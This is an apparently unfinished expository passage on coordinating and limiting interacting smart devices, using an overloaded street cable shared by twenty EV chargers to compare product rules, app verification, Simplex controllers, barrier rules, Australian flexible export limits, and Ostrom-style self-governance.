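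MUD works only where manufacturers publish accurate files and routers enforce them. It restricts where messages go but not what they contain. An intruder who takes over the charger maker's server can still order every charger to start, because the file permits that connection. The router also cannot control how the chargers affect one another through the cable.

Connection rules for small generators deal with the electricity itself. Rooftop solar panels feed the grid through an inverter, which converts their direct current into alternating current. The EU's 2016 connection code covers generators from 0.8 kW upwards. These generators must reduce their output when the grid's frequency rises above a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 hertz, in proportion to the excess. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand anywhere on the interconnected grid, so an inverter can detect a surplus at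 its own connection without receiving a message.

The size of the reduction depends on a setting called the droop, which is the percentage change in frequency that would change power by 100 per cent. With a droop of 5 per cent, a rise of 2.5 Hz above the threshold would take a generator from full output to zero. If the threshold is 50.2 Hz and the frequency reaches 50.7 Hz, a 4 kW inverter running at full power cuts its output by 0.5/2.5, or a fifth, to 3.2 kW. The gradual reduction matters because an older German rule required solar inverters to disconnect at 50.2 Hz, so all compliant inverters could have dropped out at once.

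Chargers could use voltage in a similar way and reduce their power gradually as it falls. That would be a far better product rule for the street than the abrupt pause in the earlier example, because it would respond to the load without anyone counting chargers. But voltage is usually lowest at the far end of a cable, so the households there would charge most slowly. On some cables, the wire may also overheat before the voltage falls far enough to slow the chargers.

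### The British random delay

Britain has a simpler rule for chargers. Under the 2021 regulations, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It chooses a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The owner can cancel the delay, unless doing so could endanger someone's health or safety.

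The delay is necessary partly because the same regulations require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the peak periods (8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays). Owners may change these hours, but many people keep defaults, and a cheap tariff gives them another reason to start charging at the same time. The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on the replacement rules, says the delay is meant to prevent large numbers of cars from starting at once in response to such signals, which it calls "herding".

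The street's twenty chargers start at random moments in the ten minutes after midnight, on average thirty seconds apart. The load then rises by about 14 kW a minute instead of jumping by 140 kW at midnight, but it still overloads the cable. The fifteenth charger starts, on average, about seven minutes after midnight and takes the load past the cable's 100 kW limit. By ten past twelve all twenty are running, and they draw 140 kW until the first car is full, at three o'clock or soon after.

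A longer delay would not help much. With a maximum delay of thirty minutes, the load would rise by about 4.7 kW a minute and still reach 140 kW, because every car needs three hours of charging and all the chargers would start within half an hour. To bring the average peak down to 100 kW, the chargers would have to spread their starting times over a little more than four hours. Even then, fifteen or more chargers would often run at the same time by chance, and the car of the driver who leaves at 3 a.m. might not have started charging by then. Random delays can keep events from overlapping when the events are short compared with the delay, but charging a car takes too long.

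The rule makes much more sense for the national grid. If a million 7 kW chargers started in the same second, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts. If the starts were spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by 700 megawatts a minute, which would give power stations and batteries time to respond. The total would be the same, but operators can prepare for a predictable rise more easily than for a sudden jump. The rule has little effect on the early driver, since a ten-minute delay leaves her at most 1.2 kWh short and she can cancel it.

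The government intended owners to be able to cancel the delay for a single charging session, but its consultation reports that some firms took the rule to allow owners to switch it off permanently. If everybody did that, the jump would return. The draft regulations would prevent this by restoring the delay the next time someone uses the appliance. They would also extend the delay to home batteries and to heating appliances such as heat pumps, from 31 December 2027.

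Power cuts can cause herding too. If the street loses power at one in the morning and gets it back at half past, every car still charging could resume at once. The consultation proposes that appliances wait a random time before resuming any load after a cut. This would begin as good-practice guidance, and the government intends to make it compulsory from 2029. BEAMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade body, objected to the wider package, saying its members' feedback showed they could not implement the regulations in their current form.

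Some chargers are deliberately exempt from the delay. A company that controls thousands of them may sell the grid a fast change in demand, which would be useless if it arrived ten minutes late. The company sending the signal then determines how abruptly the load changes, and a rule for the charger cannot restrain it. The government therefore plans to license these companies as well. Mondaq's *Upcoming Introduction Of Load Control Regulation* gives March 2028 as the expected start of the licence requirement.

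Firms would be exempt from the proposed licence if they adjust appliances only for the consumer's benefit and do not sell services to the grid or trade in the wholesale market. A firm whose app starts all its customers' chargers when electricity is cheapest might qualify. As the draft regulations are worded, its direct control of the chargers might also switch off the random delay. The firm could then cause a sudden jump in demand with neither the licence nor the delay as a safeguard, although the final rules may prevent this.

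### Checking smart-home automations

Researchers can examine the software that connects devices instead of testing every possible combination of devices in a laboratory. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) presents a tool that checks apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. These apps link devices through rules, such as closing a water valve when a sensor gets wet. Samsung reviewed apps for its official store one at a time and did not review apps that people shared on its forum.

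Soteria first reduces an app's code to the devices it uses, the events it responds to and the actions it takes. It then builds a model of every state the devices can be in and every event that moves them between states. Finally, a program called a model checker searches that model for any sequence of events that breaks a stated property, such as "the alarm always sounds when there is smoke".

One smoke-alarm app failed that test because a bug silenced the alarm moments after it started. In another example, two apps conflict. The first opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers when it detects smoke and heat, and the second closes the valve when it detects a leak. During a fire, the leak sensor detects water from the sprinklers, and the second app shuts them off. Each app works as intended, so reviewing either one alone would not reveal the conflict.

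Celik and colleagues tested 65 apps, 35 from the official collection and 30 from the forum, against 35 properties. Nine apps broke ten of the properties on their own. Combinations of apps produced eleven violations that no app had shown alone. Apps that pass separately can therefore fail together, but the tests don't show how often this happens in real homes, where people install different combinations and choose their own settings.

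The number of states is a serious obstacle. A water sensor and a valve, each with two states, have four joint states, but twenty such devices have more than a million. A thermostat can add a separate state for every temperature. Soteria therefore merges values that make no difference to the property, for example by treating all temperatures below a threshold as one. This simplification can produce false alarms, since the model may include sequences that cannot happen in the home.

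Celik, Tan and McDaniel followed it in 2019 with IoTGuard, which checks apps while they run. It adds code to each app that reports what the app is about to do. If the planned action violates a policy, IoTGuard blocks it or asks the user. In a simulated home with 35 SmartThings apps and 30 rules from IFTTT, a service that links different companies' products, it blocked 16 unsafe or insecure states. Because IoTGuard checks running apps, it can use the household's actual settings, which a tool that inspects the code beforehand has to assume.

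Other tools search more widely. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification* (2022) describes IoTSAN, which maps how apps depend on one another before looking for violations, and iRuler, which looks for conflicts between rules and tracks the flow of information. IoTMon looks for interactions through the physical surroundings. For example, a heater controlled by one app may warm a room enough for another app to open the window, even though neither app refers to the other. The survey also reports an evaluation that found 663 violations of confidentiality, integrity or availability in 146 real SmartThings apps. That count is not comparable with Soteria's eleven because the two evaluations checked different properties in different apps.

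All these tools need access to code or rules, and someone has to choose the right properties to check. Soteria reads apps written in Groovy, a programming language that SmartThings has since abandoned, and it cannot inspect a device whose maker keeps its software secret. The Soteria study also left out forged sensor readings. When a tool finds a conflict, a person must decide which rule takes priority. For example, keeping the water valve open protects people during a fire but may flood the house after a false alarm.

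On the charger street, such a tool could check each house and find nothing wrong, because the conflict lies between houses.

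## Limits enforced during operation and looser connections between systems

A conflict between houses is easier to catch at the cable they share. For example, a small, trusted controller could keep the chargers' combined load at or below 100 kW, which would protect the cable regardless of why demand was higher.

### Bounding behaviour instead of predicting it

A supervisor that can enforce limits on devices does not have to predict exactly what they will do. Forecasting the street's load requires working out which of the twenty chargers will run at the same time. An engineer who caps every charger at 5 kW can skip the forecast, because all twenty together draw at most 20 × 5 = 100 kW. The cap works just as well if the supplier moves the cheap hours or a software update makes every charger start at once. It holds even if an intruder controls the central scheduler, provided that no command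 from the scheduler can change it.

Limits therefore offer some protection even against events that nobody has imagined. If the fire on the hill makes all twenty drivers start charging at eleven, capped chargers will put 5 kWh into each car within an hour, enough for about 25 kilometres. Uncapped chargers would probably blow the cable's fuse, leaving every car without power.

The guarantee covers only quantities that someone thought to limit. A cap on total power, for example, doesn't ensure adequate voltage at the far end of the cable. A fuse also enforces a limit, but by cutting off every house, so the practical question is how to act earlier and less drastically.

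### Sifakis on correctness at design time

In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Joseph Sifakis doubts that a system's correctness can be guaranteed at design time. Automated checking works on a model of the whole system, and he reports that researchers have found no practical, automatic way to derive that system's properties from those of its parts. The model must also include every event that could make the system fail, and the number of such events grows rapidly as a system becomes larger and more open. Some requirements are hard to express mathematically. A Californian list of skills for self-driving cars includes responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash, which an engineer would have to restate as distances, speeds and gestures. Machine-learning software has no such requirements to check. Software trained to tell dogs from cats, for example, has no written specification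 of how they differ.

Designers of critical systems have traditionally listed the dangerous situations, built a response to those the machine can handle, and left the rest to human operators. This is expensive, and it fails when there is no operator. It also requires the product to stay the same. Sifakis notes that aircraft makers buy enough microprocessors for about fifty years of production so that the certified design never changes, while a connected car may receive new software every month.

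He proposes adaptive control, in which a controller monitors the running system and adjusts it to prevent problems. One part of the controller uses a predictive model to choose the best objective for the current state. Another plans how to reach that objective, and a third updates the model based on what the system actually does. As the load on the street rises, the objective could change from charging cheaply to protecting the cable. The planner would then decide which chargers to slow down, and the third part would correct the model if the voltage fell faster than expected.

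Sifakis divides a system's possible states into trustworthy ones, fatal ones, and flawed ones from which it can recover. He counts a system as correct if it never enters a fatal state and always recovers from flawed ones in time. A load of 70 kW on the street is trustworthy. A load of 110 kW for a few minutes is flawed but probably not fatal, since a cable takes time to heat up. The state becomes fatal if the overload lasts long enough to melt the cable's insulation.

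Sifakis still wants designers to prove predictable critical properties in advance, along with the correctness of the basic mechanisms that carry out the controller's commands, and to leave uncertain properties to monitoring. Adaptive control reduces the need for foresight but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to know which states are fatal and how quickly the system can reach them. His paper is mainly a research programme and leaves much of the architecture open. Its most useful practical advice is that a crude, fast response is often better than a refined, slow one.

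### Where the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop breaks

Engineers often organise adaptive control as a loop of four steps that share a knowledge base. In the warehouse, a robot's software monitors its battery, analyses whether the charge is below 20 per cent, plans a route to a free charging dock and executes the plan by driving the robot there. The knowledge base holds the floor plan, the threshold and the dock locations. The loop works well because somebody knew in advance what to measure and what charge counts as low.

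Pegoraro and colleagues go through the same loop and ask what happens when systems interact in unplanned ways. The visiting delivery robot blocks the loading robot and causes problems at every step.

- **Monitor:** The warehouse's sensors report on the warehouse's own machines. Its software would have to start monitoring the visitor while everything is running, without knowing which facts matter or whether the delivery company will share them.
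- **Analyse:** Rules written in advance separate normal conditions from faults. A rule may treat a stationary loading robot as a motor fault, because its author never considered a visitor, and the software would need to form a new rule on the spot.
- **Plan:** The planner needs a desired state to aim for. Nobody has settled whether the loading robot should wait, work around the visitor or call a person, and the two companies may prefer different answers.
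- **Execute:** If the loading robot backs away, it may block an aisle that a third machine needs. The correction then creates a new situation, which the software has to analyse and plan for while people are walking past.
- **Knowledge:** Each company's software has its own partial record of the floor, and there is no agreement on who should keep a shared one.

Pegoraro and colleagues argue from a scenario and did not measure how often working systems fail in each of these ways. The failures still explain the appeal of a fixed limit, which needs very little analysis or planning. If the loading robot always stops half a metre short of any object it cannot identify, it will not hit the visitor, whoever owns it. But the limit does not ensure that any boxes reach the conveyor, and the robot may stand still for hours.

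### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a system use a sophisticated controller within an enforced limit. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that performs modestly but engineers can prove safe, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the system as long as the system is in a state from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. The switch hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves that range of states.

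On the street, the complex controller could be a scheduler that learns when each household usually drives. The simple controller sets every charger to the safe default of 4.5 kW, and the switch reads a meter on the cable. To decide when to switch, an engineer has to work out how much the load can rise before the simple controller takes effect. Suppose each charger can raise its power by at most 1 kW a second, so the street's load can rise by 20 kW a second. If the meter takes up to half a second to detect a rise and the chargers take another half-second to respond, the load can grow by 20 kW, so the switch must act at 80 kW.

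A faster switch leaves less of the cable's capacity unused. If detection and response together took a quarter of a second, the load could grow by only 5 kW in that time, so the switch could wait until the load reached 95 kW. A switch set to act at 80 kW would interrupt a schedule that runs fourteen chargers at a time, but never one that runs ten.

With this arrangement, engineers need to verify only the simple controller, the switch, the meter and the link to the chargers. The scheduler's maker can update it every week, and an intruder who controls the scheduler cannot overload the cable unless he also gains access to those parts. Like a product rule, the switch works without data on anyone's departure time.

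When fourteen chargers trip the switch, the simple controller cuts their load from 98 kW to 63 kW. If the scheduler regained control immediately, it could start them again, and the load would rise and fall all night. The simple controller should therefore keep control until morning, or until a person has checked the scheduler.

The protective rule that made the street's load swing was a crude form of Simplex, since each charger had ordinary software and a simple rule that paused it at low voltage. It failed because twenty chargers responded at the same time, although each response was safe on its own. A single switch for the whole cable avoids this problem, but somebody has to own the switch. Simplex also requires a safe action to fall back on. Slowing a charger is fairly harmless, but a robotaxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance.

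### A rule for approaching the limit

The switch leaves the complex controller alone until the load becomes dangerous and then replaces it. A barrier rule restricts the controller's choices continuously, more tightly as the limit approaches. Control engineers call the quantity that the rule protects a control barrier function. On the street, it can simply be the cable's spare capacity, h = 100 − L, where L is the chargers' load in kilowatts. At every step k, the rule requires

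h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(k)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = ½, spare capacity may shrink by at most half in each step. At a load of 80 kW, the street has 20 kW to spare. It must keep at least 10 kW of that, so the next load may not exceed 90 kW. After that the load may rise to 95 kW, then to 97.5 kW, and so on.

If the street starts with spare capacity h(0), it still has at least h(0)/2ᵏ after k steps. That number never becomes negative, so the load can never exceed 100 kW. The proof does not depend on who starts a charger or why. The rule restricts only increases in load, so the load can fall at any rate.

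Real chargers that are either off or drawing 7 kW cannot follow the curve exactly. If all twenty want to start at midnight and the controller applies the rule once a minute, this happens:

| Step | Highest load allowed (kW) | Chargers running | Actual load (kW) | Spare capacity (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before midnight | – | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 49 | 51 |
| 2 | 74.5 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 85 | 12 | 84 | 16 |
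| 4 | 92 | 13 | 91 | 9 |
| 5 | 95.5 | 13 | 91 | 9 |

The fourteenth charger never starts alongside the others because it would raise the load to 98 kW, which the cable could carry but the rule, with its limit of 95.5 kW, doesn't allow. The effect is small on this street, where thirteen cars charge until about three and the other seven finish a minute or two after six. The early driver's car is ready on time only if her charger is among the first seven.

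The proof also assumes that the controller sets the whole load. If ovens and heaters can add up to 4 kW in a single step, the controller has to allow the chargers 4 kW less, so from a load of 80 kW it may plan to rise only to 86 kW. If they can add 30 kW, no rule for the chargers can guarantee safety near the limit, and the controller has to stay well below it. To use a barrier rule, somebody must know the largest sudden change people can cause, though not what they will do.

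### Operating limits for Australian homes

Australian electricity networks already send changing limits to homes, mainly for rooftop solar panels. Too much solar power exported from one street can raise the voltage or overload equipment, so networks have traditionally given each home a fixed export limit that is safe at the busiest times. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Network performance report 2026* (2026), the average fixed limit in 2025 was 5.3 kVA (about 5.3 kW for a typical home), excluding homes not allowed to export. A fixed limit wastes capacity on most days. Under a flexible limit, also called a dynamic operating envelope, the network sets a minimum and a maximum and moves the home's limit between them as conditions change.

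South Australia had to adopt the idea early because it has so much rooftop solar. Slides by SA Power Networks (2025), which runs the local grid, put the state's rooftop solar capacity at 3 gigawatts, twice its average demand. At one point rooftop panels supplied the equivalent of 113 per cent of demand, and demand on the rest of the system fell to minus 205 megawatts.

SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* describes a choice for new customers between a permanent export limit of 1.5 kW per phase, or zero in some places, and a flexible limit of up to 10 kW per phase. (Most homes have one phase, which is one live wire from the grid.) The limit applies to the whole site, so a household can use as much of its own solar power as it likes. It can run the washing machine or charge a battery without the network operator needing to know which.

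If the internet connection fails, the home falls back to its lower export limit. If it kept following the last limit it received, it could continue exporting 10 kW into a congested local grid.

Customers seem to like the flexible option. SA Power Networks' *Powering ahead* (2025) reports that more than 88 per cent of eligible customers have chosen it since July 2023. The alternative was a much lower fixed limit, though, so the figure is weak evidence of how customers would feel about remote limits if they could keep an unrestricted connection. *SAPN response to AER consultation on Flexible Export Limits* says the company told customers in an earlier trial to expect the full 10 kW 98 per cent of the time. The company now warns that capacity will decline gradually for most customers as more join, and steeply for a few.

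Only about 20,000 of the 3.1 million Australian customers who can export power had flexible limits at the end of 2025, according to the regulator's *Export Services in 2025* (2026). Over nine-tenths of those were in South Australia, although half of Australia's regulated local networks had begun to offer them. The number should grow quickly. According to *Flexible exports*, Endeavour Energy will make flexible limits the default for eligible new and upgraded systems in its part of New South Wales from November 2026, with a fixed limit of 1.5 kW for customers who decline.

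A limit works only if the equipment applies it. Since December 2021, new Australian inverters have had to reduce their exports automatically when the voltage is too high, which would protect a street even if the network's messages failed. According to the Australian Energy Regulator, three networks estimated that more than 70 per cent of the customers covered by this standard did not comply. Other networks reported much lower figures, and the networks use different methods, so the true rate is uncertain. Another 2.1 million customers have older inverters that are exempt.

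Tests after installation can find such failures. SA Power Networks checks each flexible system remotely before enrolling it, and in August 2025 it tested emergency curtailment of solar generation at 65,000 sites. Of the sites it disconnected, 0.6 per cent failed to reconnect. If it disconnected all 65,000, the safeguard caused a fault at about 390 homes or businesses. That rate is low for an emergency measure, but the faults would be a nuisance if the network used the measure every week.

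In South Australia, a household that adds a battery to existing solar panels keeps its old export limit unless it asks for a flexible one. The Straits Times' *Australia's battery boom is reshaping the grid* reports that a federal scheme had subsidised more than 500,000 home batteries by August 2026. If a network applies flexible limits only to new solar systems, a growing share of its exports could come from devices those limits don't cover.

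Retailers can coordinate home batteries through a virtual power plant, which charges and discharges many of them as if they were one power station. Only about 24 per cent of battery owners have joined one, according to the same newspaper. *Home battery owners need more flexibility to break resistance to VPPs* (Hannam, 2026) attributes the low take-up to fears of losing control and a lack of trust. An operating limit restricts owners less, because they keep control of the battery and only have to stay within a certain power.

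One home may also have to follow instructions from both a retailer and the network operator. In SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026), retailers paid customers for permission to reduce their solar output when wholesale prices were negative. The trial had to develop technical solutions so that the retailers' control systems could work with the network's limits. When both parties only set a maximum, the inverter can satisfy both by following the lower one. But if a retailer orders a battery to discharge at full power where the local network is congested, the instructions conflict, and the network's limit must take precedence.

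### How to divide the street's 100 kilowatts

The same method would protect the charger street. However, a fixed, equal limit of 5 kW would leave the early driver 6 kWh short every night, even when most of her neighbours are away and much of the cable's capacity is unused.

A controller can recalculate the limit from the number of cars plugged in. With twelve cars, each could have 100/12 = 8.3 kW, more than the 7 kW a charger can draw, so all twelve charge at that maximum and are full by three. With sixteen cars, each gets 6.25 kW and the early driver leaves 2.25 kWh short. She gets a full battery whenever fourteen or fewer cars are charging. If each of the other nineteen has an independent 60 per cent chance of being plugged in, she falls short about one night in six instead of every night.

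Counting cars doesn't help when all twenty are present, because they still get 5 kW each. Giving the early car 7 kW and dividing the other 93 kW equally would solve the problem. The other nineteen would have about 14.7 kWh each at 3:00 and could all be full by 4:12. But the controller would have to know when the early car's driver leaves. A limit can protect the cable without any information about the drivers, but sharing the cable well requires some of the same facts that a central scheduler would collect.

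### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could manage certain systems safely, however good its safeguards. His argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984) has four premises:

1. In a system with complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The people closest to them need the discretion to investigate and improvise, because central instructions cannot cover a combination that their authors never imagined.
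2. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly causes the next and there is little slack. Local people have no time to investigate, so they need to follow a central plan immediately and without argument.
3. One organisation cannot fully supply both. If it trains people to obey at once, they are poorly prepared to improvise, and if everybody improvises, it cannot rely on immediate, coordinated action.
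4. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow concluded that serious accidents in those systems are "normal", meaning they follow from the systems' structure, though they may be rare. Nuclear power stations were his main example.

The street has a little of both properties. The nightly swing is a complex interaction, and an electrician who watched the meter for ten minutes might understand it and switch off half the chargers. But the voltage falls and the chargers react within seconds, too quickly for her to intervene each time. The network company can't use what she has learned if it forbids local switching, but its schedule becomes unreliable if it lets anyone switch chargers on and off.

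The third premise is the most doubtful. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found a strict hierarchy in which even a junior member of the deck crew could halt a landing. But crews train constantly for this and all work for one navy, while households, charger makers and a network company have no such common training.

Software offers another way around the premise because it can divide the work by speed. A fixed limit handles the fast, tightly coupled part in a fraction of a second, and people keep their discretion over everything that happens within the limit. Perrow had an answer to this too, arguing that safety devices add parts and interactions of their own. The chargers' protective rule and the Australian sites that failed to reconnect both support his argument. A limit is most likely to help when it is simple enough for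 one person to understand completely.

### Islands, staged updates and things left unconnected

The dilemma weakens if a system has more slack, because people then have time to think. Engineers can loosen the connections between systems in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier has made a broad case for limiting connections between systems. In early 2016, he predicted in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that the network's overall behaviour would be unpredictable because it would result from billions of interactions, and he called for a new government agency. In a talk that year, reported in *Rise of the Machines*, he went further and said that people should not build a world where everything is connected if they cannot control it. He expected connectivity to peak, as nuclear power had in the 1970s.

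Schneier makes his fullest case for looser connections in a 2017 essay, *Security and the Internet of Things*, where he argues that "we also need to start disconnecting systems". He suggests devices that communicate only locally, systems deliberately designed not to work together, and less centralisation. He also wants connected devices to keep some basic function when they are offline. Yet he asks governments to require that different manufacturers' devices can work together, so that no company can lock its customers in. This requirement is in tension with his call for disconnection, but the two are compatible if a common standard lets owners connect their devices without obliging them to.

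**Islands.** An island is a part of a network that can run separately, so that a failure elsewhere doesn't reach it. Suppose the network company replaces the street's 100 kW cable with two separate 50 kW cables, each serving ten houses, and that an overload cuts off every house on the cable. Each smaller cable can carry seven chargers. With the same independent 60 per cent chance that each car is charging, the results are as follows:

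| | One 100 kW cable | Two 50 kW cables |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some houses lose power on a given night | 12.6 per cent | 30.7 per cent |
| Chance that the whole street loses power | 12.6 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Average number of houses cut off per night | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The islands make a blackout of the whole street much rarer, but they make small failures more common and cut off more houses on average, because spare capacity in one half of the street can no longer supply the other half when it is busy, as it can on the single cable. Islands are therefore a good choice when one large failure is much worse than several small ones, as it is for a national grid, but not when the only aim is to reduce the total number of houses cut off.

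**Staged updates.** If a manufacturer updates all its chargers at once, a faulty update can break all of them. The usual precaution is to update a small share of devices first, check for problems, and then update the rest. Schneier mentions that Tesla sent a security patch to every Model S overnight in September 2016, and he asks what vulnerabilities such a powerful feature might create.

Which devices are changed first matters if the danger comes from how they interact. For example, an update might make chargers start at exactly the same moment, which is harmless until fifteen of them share a cable. If the maker first updates a random tenth of its chargers, an average street with twenty chargers has two updated ones and nothing goes wrong. Even when half the country's chargers have the update, only about two such streets in a hundred have fifteen or more updated chargers. The maker would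 consider the trial a success, update the rest and cause overloads nearly everywhere. Updating every charger on a few streets would reveal the problem at once. Endeavour Energy is introducing its emergency control over new solar systems postcode by postcode, starting with 23 postcodes around Campbelltown, south-west of Sydney. This puts many similar devices on the same local network early.

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, releasing the fix in stages leaves the devices still waiting for it exposed for longer.

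**Varied software.** If four manufacturers each supplied five of the street's chargers, a fault in one manufacturer's clock could start only five chargers at the wrong time, a load of 5 × 7 = 35 kW. But variety doesn't help when every device follows the same signal, such as the midnight tariff. It also gives attackers four programs to search for flaws instead of one, though each flaw would affect fewer chargers.

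**Leaving things unconnected.** A charger with a mechanical timer is safe from remote intruders and faulty updates. Twenty of them set to start at midnight would still overload the cable, because they share it and the tariff even when offline. Disconnection would make the problem worse here, because the network company could no longer send the chargers a limit.

The benefits lost through isolation can be large. Briggs, Langham and Daly (2026), in *Can solar, batteries, EVs and home appliances all work together?*, argue that Australia's millions of household energy devices can serve both homes and the grid only if they are interoperable. Fischer, in *10,000 homes and businesses barred from sending solar power to grid*, draws on reporting by Renew Economy to describe how a storm on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula damaged transmission towers, cutting communities off from the main grid and leaving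 them dependent on diesel generators. To protect the generators, the network operator barred about 10,000 homes and businesses from exporting solar power, though households could still use and store their own. A 62-megawatt wind farm was also offline. The area had no large battery configured to keep its renewable supply working without the main grid.

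## Self-governance by device owners and software agents

A limit protects the cable but doesn't determine who should charge first, which the drivers know most about. Under self-governance, the drivers, or software acting for them, decide this by agreeing on a plan, which they also enforce.

### Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

The best-known argument for leaving decisions with the people who hold the facts comes from a dispute about planned economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) conceded that a panel of experts might gather most scientific knowledge in one place. He was more interested in knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. These facts change from day to day, and somebody has to turn them into statistics to send them to a central office. Statistics lump together things that differ in location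 or quality. For example, a report that twenty electric cars each need 21 kWh leaves out that one driver would happily take the bus and another has a hospital appointment at dawn.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, and relied on prices to help him fit his plans to everyone else's. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce.

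The street's midnight tariff is also a price, and it caused the overload. Unlike the prices Hayek described, which move with scarcity, it stays the same when the fifteenth car plugs in. Hayek wrote that prices work less well as they become more rigid. A local price that rose whenever the load passed 100 kW would persuade the least urgent drivers to wait, but it would have to change gradually. If twenty chargers all stopped at 12 pence and restarted at 11, they would switch off and on together, just as they did under the voltage rule. Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues add in *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems* that people read one another's intentions into price changes, and that the resulting herding can end in bubbles and crashes.

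Hayek's argument applies to facts that somebody already knows. No household knew that the chargers' protective rule would make the load swing, so leaving decisions to households would not have prevented the swings.

### What Ostrom found about shared resources

The cable is what economists call a common-pool resource, like a fishery or an irrigation canal. Whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others, and it is hard to keep anyone out. Many economists expected self-interested users to ruin such resources.

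Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, express the pessimistic view as a game about contributing to a pool. Suppose that each of n households has one unit of energy in a home battery, and that household i puts a share r_i of it into a common pool for the evening peak. Its payoff is

u_i = (α/n) × (r₁ + … + r_n) + β × (1 − r_i)

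The first term is the household's equal share of what the pool yields, and the second is the value of the energy it keeps. In this game, α is larger than β, but α/n is smaller than β. With n = 20, α = 2 and β = 1, every household gets 2 if all of them contribute everything, and 1 if nobody contributes. But a household that keeps its unit while the other nineteen contribute gets 2 × 19/20 + 1 = 2.9. A household gets back only 0.1 from each unit it contributes, compared with 1 from each unit it keeps, so a selfish household contributes nothing.

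The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had escaped this trap. *Governing the Commons* (1990) draws on fieldwork in places including Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States, where users managed shared resources without selling them off or handing them to a central authority. Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Anonymous people who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource, but they took less when allowed to talk, even though nothing bound them to keep their promises.

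Other communities failed, and Ostrom identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted. The right-hand column below applies them to the street.

| Ostrom's principle | On the charger street |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Twenty households share 100 kW |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Fourteen chargers run at once, or fewer on nights when heaters need the cable |
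| Users help to choose and change the rules | Each household has a vote on the timetable |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | A household chosen by the others reads the cable's meter |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | A warning comes first, then a week of late turns |
| Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | A neighbour without a car decides disputes the next day |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | The network company accepts any timetable that stays under 100 kW |
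| Small groups nest inside larger ones | Streets that share a substation agree on a joint limit |

This evidence comes from real communities, so it is better than a thought experiment, but it doesn't extend to every shared resource. Morçöl, a scholar of public policy, reads Ostrom as showing that people organise themselves under specific conditions and in specific domains. The street is a promising case because the same twenty households face the same problem every night. A junction is much less promising because the drivers passing through it may never meet again.

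### Taking turns and swapping them

The households can carry out the plan of fourteen and six without a central scheduler if they agree on a rota. The driver who leaves at 3 a.m. always charges first. The other nineteen households are numbered 1 to 19, and six of them charge late each night: numbers 1 to 6 on the first night, 7 to 12 on the second, 13 to 18 on the third, then 19 and 1 to 5, and so on. After nineteen nights, each has charged late six times. The load never exceeds 98 kW. A charger can calculate its turn from the date and its own number, even if its internet connection fails.

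The rota doesn't account for the kind of fact that interested Hayek. Suppose number 4 has a late turn tonight and an early one tomorrow, but has to leave at half past three. Number 9 has an early turn tonight and a late one tomorrow, so the two could swap.

Singh and Chopra propose a way for software to make and check such bargains. Each agent represents one party, and the agents deal with one another through commitments. In a commitment, a debtor promises a creditor a result if a condition is met. In their example, a nurse who takes charge of a patient commits to a physician that, if a serious cardiac event occurs within 180 minutes, the patient will receive resuscitation within five minutes.

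For tonight's half of the swap, number 9 is the debtor and number 4 the creditor. The condition is that number 4 signs over its early turn tomorrow, and the promised result is that number 9's charger stays off from midnight to three. Software can work out the state of the commitment from a few events:

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| 9 p.m.: number 9's agent sends the offer | Created, but number 9 owes nothing yet |
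| By 11.30 p.m.: number 4's agent signs over tomorrow's early turn | Detached, so number 9 now owes the result |
| 11.30 p.m. passes without the transfer | Expired |
| 3 a.m.: number 9's meter shows no energy used since midnight | Discharged |
| Number 9's meter shows charging before 3 a.m. | Violated |

Number 4's agent needs only the messages and a meter reading. It doesn't need to know how number 9's software chose to accept the swap, so that software's manufacturer can keep the code secret. Singh and Chopra want people to ask which participant is behaving correctly, rather than whether the whole system is. A commitment doesn't force anyone to keep it, and Singh and Chopra expect parties to break some rules deliberately. For example, a health service might share a patient's data despite a prohibition because sharing serves the patient.

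A harder problem arises when the two agents disagree about what happened. Messages arrive late, arrive out of order or disappear, and each agent judges the commitment by the events it has observed. If number 9's clock runs five minutes fast, its charger starts at 2.55 while its own log records three o'clock, so number 9's agent counts the promise as kept while number 4's counts it as broken. The cable's meter would read 105 kW instead of 98 kW, showing that an extra charger was running but not whose it was. Singh and Chopra leave open the research question of how far software can detect and settle such disagreements automatically.

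### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

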